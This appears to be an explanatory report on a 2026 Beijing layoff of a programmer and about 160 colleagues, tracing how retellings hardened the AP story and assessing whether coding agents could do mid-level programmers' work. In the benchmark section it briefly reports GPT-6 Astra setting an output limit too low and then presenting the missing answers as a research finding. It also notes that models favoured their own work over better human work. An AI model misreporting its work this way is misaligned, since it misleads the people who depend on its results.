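# The 2026 Beijing layoff of a programmer and about 160 colleagues after his boss asked whether AI could replace coders

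## What is known about the Beijing layoff?

Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old computer programmer, lost his job in Beijing in or before July 2026, along with about 160 colleagues. Two weeks earlier, his boss had asked him whether artificial intelligence (AI) could soon replace programmers. The layoff drew international attention in late August 2026. Some later accounts go further than the original report by presenting it as a plain case of programmers losing their work to AI.

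All public information about the layoff comes from one news story, *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026). It was published by the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency whose stories other outlets reprint. The story is a feature about how Chinese workers are coping with AI. It has about seven sentences on Fei, the programmer, who is its opening example, followed by a translator, a scriptwriter and a chemistry teacher.

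The business magazine Fortune reprinted the AP text under its own headline, in Chan and Fu's *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (2026). Other outlets kept closer to AP's milder headline about anxious workers, including the broadcaster PBS, the New York newspaper Newsday and ABC News, in *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026). All four outlets carry the same account.

The AI tools of 2026 help explain the boss's question. An AI coding agent writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human help. *造物的反噬，AI率先终结程序员* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 南风窗 whose title says roughly that AI is finishing off programmers first, describes how one team at Amazon in Seattle uses such an agent. An engineer states what the software should do, and the agent reads the relevant existing code and returns about ten design questions. Once the engineer has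 answered them, the agent writes the program.

Chinese managers had reasons to ask whether AI could replace coders. AI wrote only 20% to 30% of the code at most large Chinese internet companies in the second half of 2025, but as much as 90% of new code at some of them by mid-2026, according to LatePost's *AI 写了 90% 代码，大厂程序员的煎熬时刻* (2026). In *AI 砍掉的第一批大厂人*, the business news site 36Kr (36氪) describes executives pressing middle managers to adopt AI. One employee recalled a department head who did not know exactly what AI could do, but who kept asking staff how they used it and would not let anyone on the team fall behind. A boss asking a programmer about AI in 2026 was therefore not unusual, and the question alone is weak evidence of a plan to dismiss him. These articles are background and provide no evidence about Fei's own employer.

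### What AP reported about Fei and his bosses

In AP's wording, the boss asked whether AI "could soon replace humans in coding jobs". That question is about coding jobs in general, with no mention of Fei's post or his team's. Chan and Fu do not report what Fei answered, whether the boss asked anyone else, or whether the boss had any say in the layoff. "Boss" could mean the leader of a small team or the head of the company, and a supervisor who feared for his own job might have asked the same question.

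According to the story, Fei had doubted until recently that AI could do programming work perfectly, while his bosses thought it was "close enough". That phrase is the reporters' paraphrase, and the story quotes none of his bosses. The two opinions are compatible, because Fei was judging AI against perfect work and his bosses were judging it against work good enough to use. An employer comparing a programmer's wages with the cost of fixing an agent's mistakes would care about whether the work is good enough to use.

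This remark about the bosses is the closest thing to a motive in the story, but it falls well short of explaining the layoff. Managers who believe that AI codes tolerably well may still cut staff because a product has failed or money has run out, or they may cut nobody.

Fei seems to have come to share their view. "Mid-level coders' job are essentially replaceable in most of the cases," he told AP. He added that people have to use AI because everyone else does, even if it ends in disaster and the replacement of all humans. It is unclear whether he counts himself as a mid-level coder, since the story does not give his rank or years of experience.

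The programmer witnessed both his boss's question and the dismissal, and he knows the work. The story doesn't indicate that he has any special knowledge of why the company laid off about 160 people, and it doesn't quote him on the reasons or say that he blames AI for the loss of his own job. Its other details about him concern the career break he has taken since, during which he makes short videos.

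Chan and Fu never write that AI replaced Fei, but the order of their sentences suggests it. Directly after describing his dismissal, they call it "an increasingly common scenario" as AI reshapes China's job market. In the next paragraph, they write that the rapid adoption of AI is pushing people out of work or leaving them afraid that it might. Much later, they write that Chinese technology giants have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, "partly due to AI". But they give no count of cases like Fei's, and they don't say that his employer was one of the giants, or even a technology company. Establishing whether AI caused his dismissal would require evidence from outside the story.

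### When it happened

AP does not date the question or the layoff. The best evidence is in two photograph captions that Newsday printed with Associated Press' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026). Both call Fei "a former software engineer" and describe him at home in Beijing on 13 July 2026, at his computer in one picture and giving an interview in the other, so he had lost his job by then. Counting back two weeks puts the boss's question no later than about 29 June.

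Both are latest possible dates, and nothing in the story sets an earliest one. The phrase "until recently", which describes Fei's doubts about AI, suggests that events had moved quickly, but it could mean a few weeks or most of a year.

AP released the story at 11:42 pm on 23 August, New York time, which was late morning on 24 August in Beijing. Fortune's version followed about ten and a half hours later. The layoff had happened at least six weeks before that, so it did not take place in August. Readers of Fortune's reprint could easily misdate the layoff, because the caption describes Fei working from home but leaves out the July date.

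The known dates fit a dismissal either in the spring or at the end of June 2026. LatePost and 36Kr both report that 30 June was the last working day for so many dismissed programmers that "630" became a catchphrase on Chinese social media. Fei may have been one of them, but he could just as well have been dismissed in the spring. LatePost also describes a manager whose company cut staff within weeks of the Spring Festival holiday in February.

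That manager's superiors told him before the holiday that cuts were coming and gave him a quota of nearly 25% of his department. He spent the break deciding whom to dismiss and held the meetings after it, so weeks passed between the decision and the dismissals. If Fei's employer worked at a similar pace, it may have settled on the layoff before the boss asked Fei about AI, in which case his answer could not have prompted it. The boss might have been looking for reassurance about a decision already made, or might not have known about it. AP reports that the dismissal came two weeks after the conversation, but not when the employer decided on the layoff.

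### What remains unknown

The gaps in the record are large, and most of them bear directly on what the event means.

- The employer's name, business and size. AP gives more about the scriptwriter, Wang Zhicheng, whose former employer made animated educational videos for children and whose parent company laid off roughly half of its 13 scriptwriters. There is no such description for Fei. Size matters a good deal here, because 160 people could be nearly the whole of a small company or a sliver of a very large one.
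- The date of the layoff, beyond the limit that the July photographs set.
- The reason the company gave, if it gave one. The story quotes no dismissal notice and no internal announcement.
- Any comment from the company. No spokesperson appears, and there is no line saying that AP asked for comment or that the company declined.
- The severance. AP does not say what Fei or the others received, whether they signed agreements to leave, or whether anyone disputed the terms. Without those facts nobody can judge whether this particular layoff was lawful.
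- Who the 160 were. AP calls them colleagues. They may all have been programmers, or one team, or a whole line of business with its designers, testers and sales staff. The more of them did something other than write code, the less a coding agent could explain.
- Where they worked. AP places Fei's job in Beijing and is silent about the location of the others.
- What happened to the work. The company may have handed it to AI agents, spread it among the remaining staff, sent it to a contractor or dropped it.

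The last of these would be the most useful for judging displacement, meaning the loss of a job because a machine or program now does its tasks. If a smaller team with coding agents kept maintaining the same software, that would be strong evidence of displacement. If the company shut the product down, AI would not have taken over the laid-off workers' tasks. AP's story is compatible with both possibilities.

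A statement from the company might not settle the matter either. LatePost reported that, as of 1 July 2026, no Chinese company had publicly announced layoffs because AI was replacing staff. Companies instead stopped hiring, let contracts lapse or spoke of business adjustments. An employer's silence about AI is therefore poor evidence that AI played no part.

No later report in English or Chinese appears to have filled any of these gaps by early December 2026. A Chinese account of the same layoff might exist but be hard to match to Fei, because AP prints his name only in Latin letters, which could stand for several combinations of Chinese characters. The other details do not identify the employer. Many companies in a city of more than 20 million people could have cut about 160 jobs, and a guess could link the layoff to the wrong one.

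### How retellings hardened the claim

The story lost some of its qualifications almost immediately. Fortune's headline omits "soon" from the question and "about" from the number of colleagues. It also places all the job losses in Beijing, while AP placed only Fei's there. Headlines have to be short, and AP's full text appeared directly below. Fortune's photo caption adds that Fei lost his job "amid China's AI boom", which is accurate about the timing but could lead readers to infer that the boom caused the layoff.

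Other versions had no such text beneath them. On 26 August the Israeli news site Walla retold the story in Hebrew under a headline about a worker asked whether AI can replace programmers, *העובד נשאל אם AI יכול להחליף מתכנתים* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that turns news reports into entries on harm from AI. Its entry on the AP story is titled *AI Adoption in China Leads to Widespread Job Losses and Worker Anxiety*. On 20 September the Indian news agency IANS published *China’s AI push raises fears of job losses* (2026), which credits its account to a report by the American business site Quartz.

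| Version | What the boss or employer did | Number | Stated link between AI and the layoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and Fu, AP text | Asked if AI "could soon replace humans in coding jobs" | "about 160 of his colleagues" | None |
| Chan and Fu, Fortune headline | Asked "if AI could replace human coders" | "160 colleagues" | None; the layoff follows the question |
| Walla, summary | Asked how far AI can already do programmers' work | About 160 colleagues | None; the layoff follows the question |
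| OECD, monitor entry | Nothing about a question | "over 160 colleagues" | Laid off "as AI replaces human roles" |
| IANS, news item | "began exploring" whether AI could do coding tasks | "around 160 employees", Fei included | The layoff follows the exploring |

Walla changed the boss's question from what AI may soon do to what it can already do, which makes him sound closer to acting on the answer. The page's browser title also shortens the time between the question and the worker losing his job, from the two weeks AP reported to "a moment". However, Walla's summary presents the episode as the programmer's own account, which is more careful than AP's opening.

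The OECD entry changes AP's account the most. It turns "about 160" into "over 160", which AP's wording does not support. It also replaces the boss's question with a flat statement that the workers lost their jobs as AI took over human roles. The phrasing lets a reader assume that all of them were programmers. The entry is labeled as AI-generated, and a notice on the page warns against treating it as the official view of the OECD or its members.

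The monitor sorts events into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it might. It classed this one as an incident, on the grounds that the use of AI had "directly led" to harm and to violations of labour rights. The entry covers the whole AP feature, including the translator who said that pay in his field had fallen by more than half, so the classification does not rest on Fei's case alone. However, Chan and Fu report no violations of labour rights and no cause for the Beijing layoff. A researcher who uses the monitor to count AI incidents would still count this one as harm that AI has already done. The entry also lists the industry concerned as "IT infrastructure and hosting", but this is the monitor's own label and is not evidence of what Fei's employer did.

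AP reported that a boss asked one programmer, Fei, whether AI could replace coders. IANS reported that Fei lost his job after his employer began exploring whether AI could perform coding tasks, which sounds like a company project. The IANS item mentions no new interview with Fei, no company document and no statement from the employer, so the "exploring" is most likely the boss's single question reworded. Fei told AP that mid-level coding jobs were replaceable in most cases, but IANS attributed a weaker claim to him, that many such roles are becoming replaceable as AI improves. IANS also wrote that he had "stepped away from the tech industry", which sounds more permanent than the career break AP described. Either Quartz or IANS may have introduced these changes.

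## Could AI do a mid-level programmer's work in 2026?

Fei's statement that mid-level coders are mostly replaceable is fairly accurate for writing code to a clear description, but less so for the rest of the job. In the best tests of 2026, AI coding agents working alone still produced many changes that an experienced reviewer would have rejected, and the Chinese models that a Beijing company could most easily use did worse than the leading American ones. But an employer can cut staff long before an agent can do a whole job, if agents save enough hours across a team for fewer people to do the same work.

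### How an agent changes a program

A mid-level programmer can usually build a feature without close supervision but does not decide how the whole system fits together. The programmer takes a request, often a vague one, finds out what the person wants, chooses a design, writes the code and tests it. A colleague then reviews the code, and someone has to keep it working as everything around it changes. On a personal technology blog, Dubach (2026) estimates that writing code is only 25% to 35% of the work of producing software.

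Coding agents now take part in most of these steps. A good example comes from Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, who work at Cognition, the American company behind the coding agent Devin. Their task concerns an open-source program, meaning one whose code anyone may read and reuse. The program prints warnings from many places in its code, and the request is to send them all through one new function. An agent would go about it roughly like this:

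1. It reads the request and the project's written rules on formatting and testing.
2. It searches the existing code for every place that prints a warning, and plans the change.
3. It writes the new function and replaces the old lines.
4. It compiles the program, runs the tests, reads any error messages and corrects the code, repeating this until the errors stop.
5. It submits the change to a maintainer, the person responsible for the program, who decides whether to merge it into the shared code.

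Claude Opus 4.8, then the strongest model in Cognition's tests, consistently failed this task at the last step. When a warning ran over several lines, the model sent the first line through the new function and printed the others the old way. Users would see the same text, but if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of each would go there. A maintainer would refuse the code for that reason, but an ordinary test of the program's output would not catch the problem.

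People also step in before and during the work. Someone has to decide what the program should do, which can take several conversations with colleagues who want different things. An agent may then need answers to design questions. The agent at Amazon in Seattle asked its engineer about ten. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), drawing on the company's experience with Devin, says people usually intervene because models struggle to infer what the user intends, to respect unwritten constraints, and to anticipate the long-term consequences of a change.

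Maintenance has exposed other faults. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes how an earlier model used by Cognition's engineers technically finished moving a database to a new system but introduced a series of subtle bugs. When something broke in a running service, earlier models tended to confidently present the first plausible cause as the answer, so engineers learned to ignore them. Anthropic published this account to promote a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and had every reason to make the old ones look bad. Still, such faults take extra work to fix because somebody has to find them first.

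Some programmers in China already spend most of their working time correcting what AI produces. The website index.vn, retelling a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, describes a freelance programmer in Shandong named Qin, who has more than ten years' experience. His clients now produce a rough version with AI and he edits it, for about half of what a project used to pay. "Feels like I'm working for AI," he said. His clients still need a programmer, but they either buy less of his time or pay less for it.

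### Which agents a Beijing company could use

Chinese programmers had AI tools well before 2026. The business magazine Caixin (2024) reported in October 2024 that Baidu, Alibaba and Ant Group had introduced coding assistants. Assistants at the time mainly suggested lines of code as a programmer typed. Less than a year later, *The Diminishing Allure of the Golden Rice Bowl for Programmers* (Tang, Ma and Lu, 2025) described AI as automating simple coding tasks and raising the skill level expected of developers.

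By mid-2026 a company in Beijing could run a full coding agent on a Chinese model. In Lu and colleagues' tests that June, the strongest model that a company could download and run on its own computers was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. American models did better, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not officially offer their services in mainland China. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, was much stronger, but the paper describing it dates from July 2026, so the model may have come too late to play any part in the layoff. AP does not report whether Fei's employer used AI tools, or which ones.

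Price was probably not much of an obstacle. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the most expensive models of the autumn, cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the rates fell to $8 and $40 with its successor on 9 November. An agent that read two million tokens of code and wrote 100,000 to make one change would cost $25 at the older rates and $20 at the newer ones. Both are likely well below a day's pay for a mid-level programmer in Beijing.

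Cheaper models were not far behind on some tests. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) presents a coding model that the company built by further training the Chinese model Kimi K3. SWE-2 came within one point of Fable 5.1 on Cognition's own benchmark and cost 64% less. Cognition is an American firm that competes in this market, so its choice of Kimi K3 as a starting point suggests that Chinese models had become good by then.

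Chinese companies used such tools heavily, but estimates of how much vary widely. LatePost's figure, at the high end, is that AI wrote up to 90% of new code at some large internet companies. Shi Wenyu, a senior programmer at a large Beijing technology firm, put the share at his own company at more than 30%, according to a report retold by index.vn. Neither number measures how much of the programmers' work AI had taken over, because an agent can write 90% of the code while people spend their day deciding what it should write and checking the result.

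### Would a reviewer accept the code?

Most older coding benchmarks only test whether a program works. Cognition's FrontierCode also measures whether a maintainer would merge the change, which is much closer to what an employer needs to know. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. In the version described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the agent gets a copy of the project and a single issue to resolve without human help. It may use the internet, but a run scores zero if it draws unfairly on sources containing the solution. Tests the agent has not seen then check that the change works and breaks nothing else, and a list of requirements written by the maintainer covers such things as style and the project's conventions.

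Some of those requirements are essential, and a change that misses any of them scores zero. A change that meets them all earns a score based on how many of the other requirements it meets. Version 2.0, published on 27 October 2026, made the test harder. Its model solutions touch 67% more files and alter 89% more lines than those of version 1.1, and Cognition added unstated requirements that a careful programmer would infer. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

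The table shows the leading results, including the November score from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Version of FrontierCode | Date of results | Best model listed | Best Chinese model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 100 hardest tasks | 8 June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 34.3% | Kimi K2.6, 16% |
| 1.1, 100 hardest tasks | 10 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 53.3% | Kimi K3, 44.2% |
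| 2.0 | 27 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 45.5% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% |
| 2.0 | 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 49.1% | – |

Fei's employer could have seen only the June results before the layoff, and not even those if the layoff happened in the spring. The results from September onwards are for better models than anyone had when the boss asked his question.

The gap between the Chinese and American models was wider on harder tests. On version 1.1, Kimi K3 was 9 points behind GPT-6 Astra. On version 2.0 it scored 17.7% to Astra's 42.8%, a gap of 25 points. The gap also widened on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In Cognition's September results, Kimi K3 scored 88.3% to Astra's 89.9% on an older version, but 21.5% to Astra's 57.9% on the newest one. A manager who tried a Chinese agent on small, well-described jobs could easily have overestimated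 it.

The share of the agent's changes that a maintainer would accept must be at least as high as the average score of 49.1%, and is probably higher, because even an acceptable change rarely earns full marks. The tasks are also harder than a mid-level programmer's usual work. On the June version, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

Cognition lists only AI models, so there is no human score to compare these with. A mid-level programmer who had never seen the project might also fail many of the tasks. The standard may even be stricter than the one real maintainers apply, since in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0 the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted. A commercial employer with a deadline might settle for less, as Fei's bosses seem to have been ready to do when they thought AI was "close enough".

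Outsiders can't easily check these results because Cognition keeps the tasks secret so that models cannot train on them. Cognition also sells a coding agent. Epoch AI, a research group that reviews other organisations' benchmarks, rated version 1.1 "Not enough info". The exact percentages deserve some caution, though the rating does not mean the benchmark is flawed.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each piece of work against the requirements they would apply to an employee and published the results in October in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but the staff would have rejected or revised every piece.

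In that test, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that shows the risk of leaving an agent unsupervised. It ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about what those models could do. In the test as a whole, models generally did better on clearly defined work, including coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement.

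In the next round, published on 17 November, Hong (2026) again found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. If the October and November rounds are comparable, the Claude models gained 17 points in a few weeks. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which is a weakness in a reviewer. Epoch's employees are mostly researchers, so these results bear on programmers only indirectly.

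Whole freelance projects are harder still. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems by having them carry out paid online projects from start to finish. The best result rose from 2.5% of projects in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the lead, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Only some of the projects involve software; others are in fields such as architecture and animation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the 3D model it delivered was malformed.

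### Do agents make programmers faster?

An AI agent that often fails when working alone may still save a programmer a lot of time. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI, ran the best-known test of whether AI saves programmers time between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools were far weaker than those of 2026.

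In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with results reported in February (METR, 2026). It involved 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, and more than 800 tasks from their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, were told at random whether they could use AI for it, and recorded how long it took. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. For the other 47, tasks took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

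METR itself considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so those who expected the most from it tended to stay out of the trial. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. The trial therefore had the least data on the tasks where an agent saves the most time. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

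The trial ended months before the layoff, and it compares poorly with a Chinese company's situation because its subjects were experts on code they knew well. A mid-level programmer working on a less familiar system might gain more from an agent, or might miss more of its mistakes. Results for whole organisations are also mixed. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (Dubach, 2026) cites DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, which linked AI adoption to more frequent delivery of changes but also to greater instability, meaning that more of those changes go wrong.

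No controlled trial has yet reliably measured how the AI agents of mid-2026 affected programmers' speed, so any estimate of how many programmers an employer could do without rests on assumptions.

### From saved hours to surplus programmers

Suppose a team of 100 programmers spends 40% of its hours writing code, and AI agents cut that time to a third. The coding would then take about 13 people instead of 40. The rest of the work would still take 60, so the team would need about 73 people to produce the same output. About 27 would be surplus, even though no agent could do the whole of anyone's job.

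Now suppose the company wants more software because software has become cheaper to make. With agents, 100 people can produce 100/73.3, or about 1.36 times as much as before. The company therefore needs all 100 if demand rises by 36%, and has to hire if demand rises by more.

If writing code takes a share *s* of the hours and agents make it *k* times as fast, the team needs a fraction 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* of its former staff. The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as these variations show.

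| Assumption | People needed for the same output | Rise in demand that would keep all 100 busy |
|---|---|---|
| Coding is 40% of hours and falls to a third | 73 | 36% |
| Coding is 30% of hours and falls to a third | 80 | 25% |
| Coding is 40% of hours and takes no time at all | 60 | 67% |
| Coding falls from 40% of hours to a third of that, but checking and repairing AI code adds work for 10 people | 83 | 20% |
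| Coding falls from 40% of hours to a third of that, and agents also save a quarter of all other work | 58 | 71% |

Even if AI wrote all the code perfectly, there would still be work for 60 people under the original split of hours. An employer could get much below that only if agents also helped with design, testing and review, which they had begun to do by 2026. But if checking and fixing AI-written code took up the time of 27 people, the whole saving would be gone. If the 18% saving in METR's trial applied to all of a team's work, 82 people would be enough, a smaller reduction than in most of these rows. METR thinks the true saving was larger.

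The example also shows how an AI can take over tasks without replacing anyone. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. The people who used to make the charts still have plenty of other duties. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers the newest models almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that using a computer is just one task among many in most actual jobs. Programming is more exposed than most jobs in this respect because so much of it happens on a computer.

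The arithmetic assumes a company can add and remove hours freely. In practice, the surplus equivalent to 27 people is a quarter of everyone's week, spread across many small teams, and each team may need to keep at least one person who understands its system. To cut jobs in line with the saved hours, managers have to merge teams and hand over responsibilities, which takes time and loses undocumented knowledge of the code.

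Demand is the hardest part to predict. Cheaper software leads companies to take on projects they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would have been infeasible without it, and such work displaces nobody. But growth in demand across the economy does not protect the staff of a company whose product is losing customers. The new work may also come a year after the cuts, or go to a different sort of programmer. Shujing He, an analyst at the research firm Plenum whom Chan and Fu interviewed, expects workers with roles narrowly concentrated in areas such as software development to face the greater risk. A mid-level programmer who mostly turns other people's designs into code fits that description better than one who also does design work and deals with customers.

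If the basic example applied to the Beijing layoff, a group of roughly 600 programmers would have had about 160 more than it needed, assuming demand stayed flat and everyone dismissed wrote code. AP reports none of these details, so the comparison cannot confirm anything. But the employer could have made a cut this large without an agent that could do Fei's whole job. It would only have had to save, or expect to save, about a quarter of its programmers' time.

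## Did AI cause the cuts, in Beijing and at other Chinese technology companies?

The public evidence does not show whether AI caused the Beijing layoff. Elsewhere in China, there is decent evidence that AI has cost some people their jobs, mostly through small cuts among contractors, junior staff and people who produce media content. The largest reported total, 130,000 jobs lost at five technology companies, is unreliable because most of the traceable losses came from the sale of a supermarket business or from cuts made years earlier.

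### A question followed by a layoff

The layoff that Chan and Fu reported could easily have followed the boss's question by coincidence. Suppose that in any two weeks, one Chinese programmer in ten talks with a manager about whether AI will replace coders. Of every 1,000 programmers who lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, about 100 will have had that conversation in the two weeks before. Reporters writing about fear of AI would naturally open their story with one of those 100.

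The boss's question is still some evidence that AI was behind the layoff if bosses ask it more often before AI-related cuts than before others. Suppose, using invented figures, that three bosses in ten ask it in the fortnight before an AI-related cut, and one in ten before any other cut. A reader who first gave AI a one-in-four chance of being behind the layoff should then raise that to one in two. The question would amount to proof only if the first rate were many times the second.

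At least four explanations fit what happened in Beijing:

- AI agents were already doing much of the dismissed workers' coding.
- Managers expected agents to be able to do it soon, and cut staff in advance.
- The company moved money from wages to AI, for example to pay for computing power, whether or not AI could do the dismissed workers' jobs.
- The cuts had other causes, such as falling sales, a cancelled product or a wish for younger staff.

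Each would leave different traces in the company's records and in the workload of the people who stayed.

| Explanation | Evidence it would leave | What AP reports about Fei's employer |
|---|---|---|
| Agents already did the work | Heavy use of agents before the layoff; the same software still running afterwards with fewer people and no new contractors | Fei's bosses thought AI was "close enough" |
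| Managers expected agents to do it soon | Forecasts with staffing targets; overloaded teams or rehiring if the forecast was wrong | A boss asked whether AI could "soon" replace coders |
| Money moved from wages to AI | An AI budget that rose as the wage bill fell; cuts in teams whose work AI could not do | Nothing |
| Other causes | Falling revenue or a closed product; cuts that hit other staff as hard as programmers | Nothing |

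Both pieces of evidence in the table come from Fei's side. If AI was involved, the word "soon" slightly favors the explanation that the boss expected AI to take over the coding over the explanation that it already had, since a boss whose agents already did the coding would have had less reason to ask. The lack of evidence for the last two explanations doesn't count against them, because AP did not report on the company's finances.

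The evidence is fuller for some cuts at other employers. Wu Qiong, an AI data analyst, lost her job after her employer automated her repetitive tasks, according to an AI-generated digest of a June 2026 Caixin article. The same digest describes streaming platforms that fired contractors in the mistaken belief that AI could do their sorting work. The platforms had to give that work to full-time employees, and the resulting bottlenecks hurt niche artists.

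*AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Meta have openly said they needed to cut staff to free up cash while spending heavily on AI infrastructure. A programmer who loses a job this way has lost it because of AI, but this isn't displacement, because the job can be cut without an AI system taking over the work.

Layoffs unrelated to AI were common in Chinese technology long before coding agents. Caixin (2025) reports that Yang Yu lost an operations job at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2022 when the company scrapped her project. It also reports that Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, began signalling that year that its staff were too old on average. In 2023 Tencent dismissed a 45-year-old employee, Wu Yu, in a restructuring, six months after awarding her stock options. Fei was 40, so age could have affected who lost their jobs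 in Beijing, but it would not explain why the company wanted to cut about 160 people.

An economic slowdown can also give a company a reason to cut jobs while AI makes the cuts seem workable. The Caixin digest attributes layoffs to the slowdown, but adds that AI lets companies keep up their output with fewer people. A company short of money might once have hesitated to dismiss programmers because its product would suffer, but coding agents give it less reason to hesitate. A useful test of AI's role is whether the employer would have cut the same jobs at the same time if coding agents had not existed. Applying that test to the Beijing layoff would require the company's accounts and internal plans.

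### Why companies blame AI or avoid mentioning it

Employers' public statements are not a reliable guide to why they cut staff. In the United States, the main worry is AI washing, which means blaming job cuts on AI when they have other causes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told CNBC-TV18 at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do" (Fortune, 2026). He added that AI was also displacing some workers, but he did not know the proportions. Altman sells the technology, so he has an interest both in playing down its harm and in persuading people that it works.

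Attributing layoffs to AI rather than weak sales can make a company look efficient and modern instead of troubled. Investors sometimes reward this explanation, and shares in Block, an American financial technology company, jumped when it said it would cut staff because of AI.

Block seems to be an exception, though. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, describes a study of hundreds of announcements of AI investment and of layoffs by American public companies over five years. On average, share prices barely moved after AI-related layoffs, and in more than half of cases the reaction was negative or close to zero. In June 2026 the Taiwanese site TechNews reported on a CNBC analysis of 23 large American companies that had announced such cuts. Shares in 13 of them (56%) fell afterwards, by an average of 25%. Falls that big probably built up over months and had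 several causes, but neither analysis suggests that crediting AI reliably lifts the share price. Executives may still credit AI in the hope of a jump like Block's.

The cuts do not seem to raise companies' returns from automation either. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025. Their companies all had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% said their companies had cut staff, but companies with high returns from automation had done so at nearly the same rate as those with modest or negative results.

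If agents had already taken over the work of the people who left, the cuts should have been deeper where the technology was paying off. Gartner's result fits better with companies cutting in advance, or to make room in the budget. Helen Poitevin, an analyst who worked on the study, told Angelo that the reductions looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". This evidence is limited because the survey covered older kinds of automation as well as AI agents, it predates the much better agents of 2026, and the 80% figure includes companies that cut staff for other reasons. Gartner also sells advice on how to use AI well, so it has a reason to argue that layoffs are the wrong approach.

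Ma found more direct signs that companies move money from wages to AI. Some companies in the study began dismissing staff before they invested in AI, to free up capital. Ma also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta study in which about 90% of executives said AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. Productivity gains can therefore hardly explain layoffs at those companies.

AI washing also distorts the most widely quoted count of AI layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tallies job cuts by the reasons employers give. It attributed 49,135 cuts to AI in roughly the first four months of 2026. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) put the year's figure at 112,000 by August and called the evidence for AI's role patchy. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026)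 was more sceptical and reported that American labour data did not support the figure. A rise in the count could mean that AI is replacing more workers, or that more employers are citing it as a reason.

Chinese employers have good reason to avoid naming AI as the reason for layoffs. Chinese courts have ruled against companies that dismissed workers in order to replace them with AI, so naming it gives the worker an argument against the dismissal. Naming AI is also politically risky, because the government wants companies to adopt AI quickly but does not want visible mass unemployment. A company may therefore boast to investors about how much of its code AI writes but leave AI out of its dismissal letters.

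LatePost found that, as of 1 July 2026, no Chinese company had publicly attributed layoffs to AI, so a count like Challenger's would have been zero in China. That zero is no more believable than the American figure of 112,000. Fei's employer has made no known public statement about the layoff, so it cannot be accused of AI washing.

### Quiet cuts at Chinese companies

Companies won't discuss whether AI caused their cuts, so the best evidence comes from workers. On 10 June 2026 Reuters published interviews with nine of them, from technology, entertainment and advertising. The Daily Herald reprinted the story as *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs in AI adoption*. Reuters found that companies were making small, unannounced cuts to gain from AI without attracting the government's attention.

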